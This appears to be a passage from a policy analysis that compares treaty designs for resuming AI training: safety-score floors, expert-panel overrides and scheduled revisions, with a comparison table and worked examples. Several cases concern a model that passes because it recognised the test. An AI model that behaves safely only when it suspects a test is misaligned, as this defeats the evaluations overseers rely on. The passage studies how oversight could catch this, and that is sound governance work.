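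- Under a two-way presumption, the score decides unless the panel gives sufficient reasons for departing from it.
- Under a hard floor with a one-way override and scheduled revision, the panel must approve every model and can never waive the floor. It may refuse a model that passes only for stated reasons that expire, apart from one 30-day delay on suspicion. It can void a broken test, and governments review the floor every year.

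| Case | Floor alone | Panel alone | Hard floor, then panel | Two-way presumption | One-way override with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes because it recognised the test | Resumes | On hold if the panel notices | On hold if the panel notices | On hold only if the evidence rebuts the presumption | On hold if the panel finds evidence, with a condition for retesting |
| The model misses on a measure later found faulty | On hold | Resumes if the panel is convinced | On hold | Resumes by waiver | On hold until a valid test or a revision |
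| The model passes, but experts feel uneasy and can't say why | Resumes | On hold for as long as the panel wants | On hold for as long as the panel wants | Resumes | On hold for 30 days, then resumes unless the panel finds a problem |
| The model passes, but one government refuses to accept it | Resumes | Panel decides | Panel decides | Resumes unless there is evidence to rebut the presumption | Resumes if the panel approves after answering the objection |

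The one-way override with scheduled revision seems the best of the five, although it is slower than some of the others and not always safer. Its main advantage is that the panel cannot excuse a bad score, and everyone can see how the score might stop being the standard.

A rule that uses the floor alone cannot respond when a model recognises the test, and the other designs can respond only if the panel notices. Suppose the panel finds transcripts in which the model writes that it is probably in a test. A panel with complete discretion can refuse to let training resume, but the developer may not learn what to fix. Under a two-way presumption, training may still resume if objectors have to show that the model is probably unsafe. Under a one-way override, the panel can refuse if the transcripts leave it less confident than the treaty requires, but it has to cite them and specify a retest that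 the model could pass.

Faulty measures are the most difficult case for any hard floor. Suppose a model takes 140 unsafe actions in a million tasks, and investigators later trace 60 of them to a broken test environment. A panel acting alone or under a two-way presumption could let training resume immediately. But it could also use that power to excuse a real failure, much as managers overruled the hiring test too often. With a one-way override, the panel would void all the results from that environment and order new tasks, which might take a few weeks. If the definition of an unsafe action is faulty, new tasks won't help, and the developer has to wait for a revision. If reviews are annual and faults come to light at random times, that wait would average six months. Governments could shorten it by holding an early review whenever the panel certifies a fault that affects every model.

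Requiring experts to justify their decisions does the most harm when they are uneasy about a model but can't explain why. A panel that needn't give reasons can act on a suspicion immediately, but it can also keep a safe model on hold indefinitely because its members dislike the developer. With a one-way override, the panel has only 30 days to turn its suspicion into a test, and it may not succeed. Suppose experts are uneasy about ten models, two of which are unsafe, and the extra tests catch one of the two. Letting the other nine resume causes one false resumption, whereas refusing all ten causes eight false holds. If a false resumption is 8 times as bad as a false hold, the two policies do equal harm. At that ratio, if the experts' unease is any more accurate and the tests still catch only half of the unsafe models, it would be better to refuse. A treaty could allow a second delay if another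 group of experts, working separately, has the same suspicion about the model.

None of the five designs gives a single government a veto. If the panel decides alone, a government that objects may lobby its members in private, and nobody else will know whether that changed the result. Under a two-way presumption, the government has to persuade the panel that the score is misleading. Under a one-way override, it would submit its objection in writing, and the panel would have to answer before approving the model. If the government thinks a floor of 1 in 10,000 is too lax for any model, it can propose a stricter one at the next review, where other governments can judge the argument without considering a particular company's application. If it objects to more capable AI however safe the model is, more evidence won't resolve the objection. The government would need a separate political approval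 process, with rules for resolving deadlocks, or a right to withdraw.
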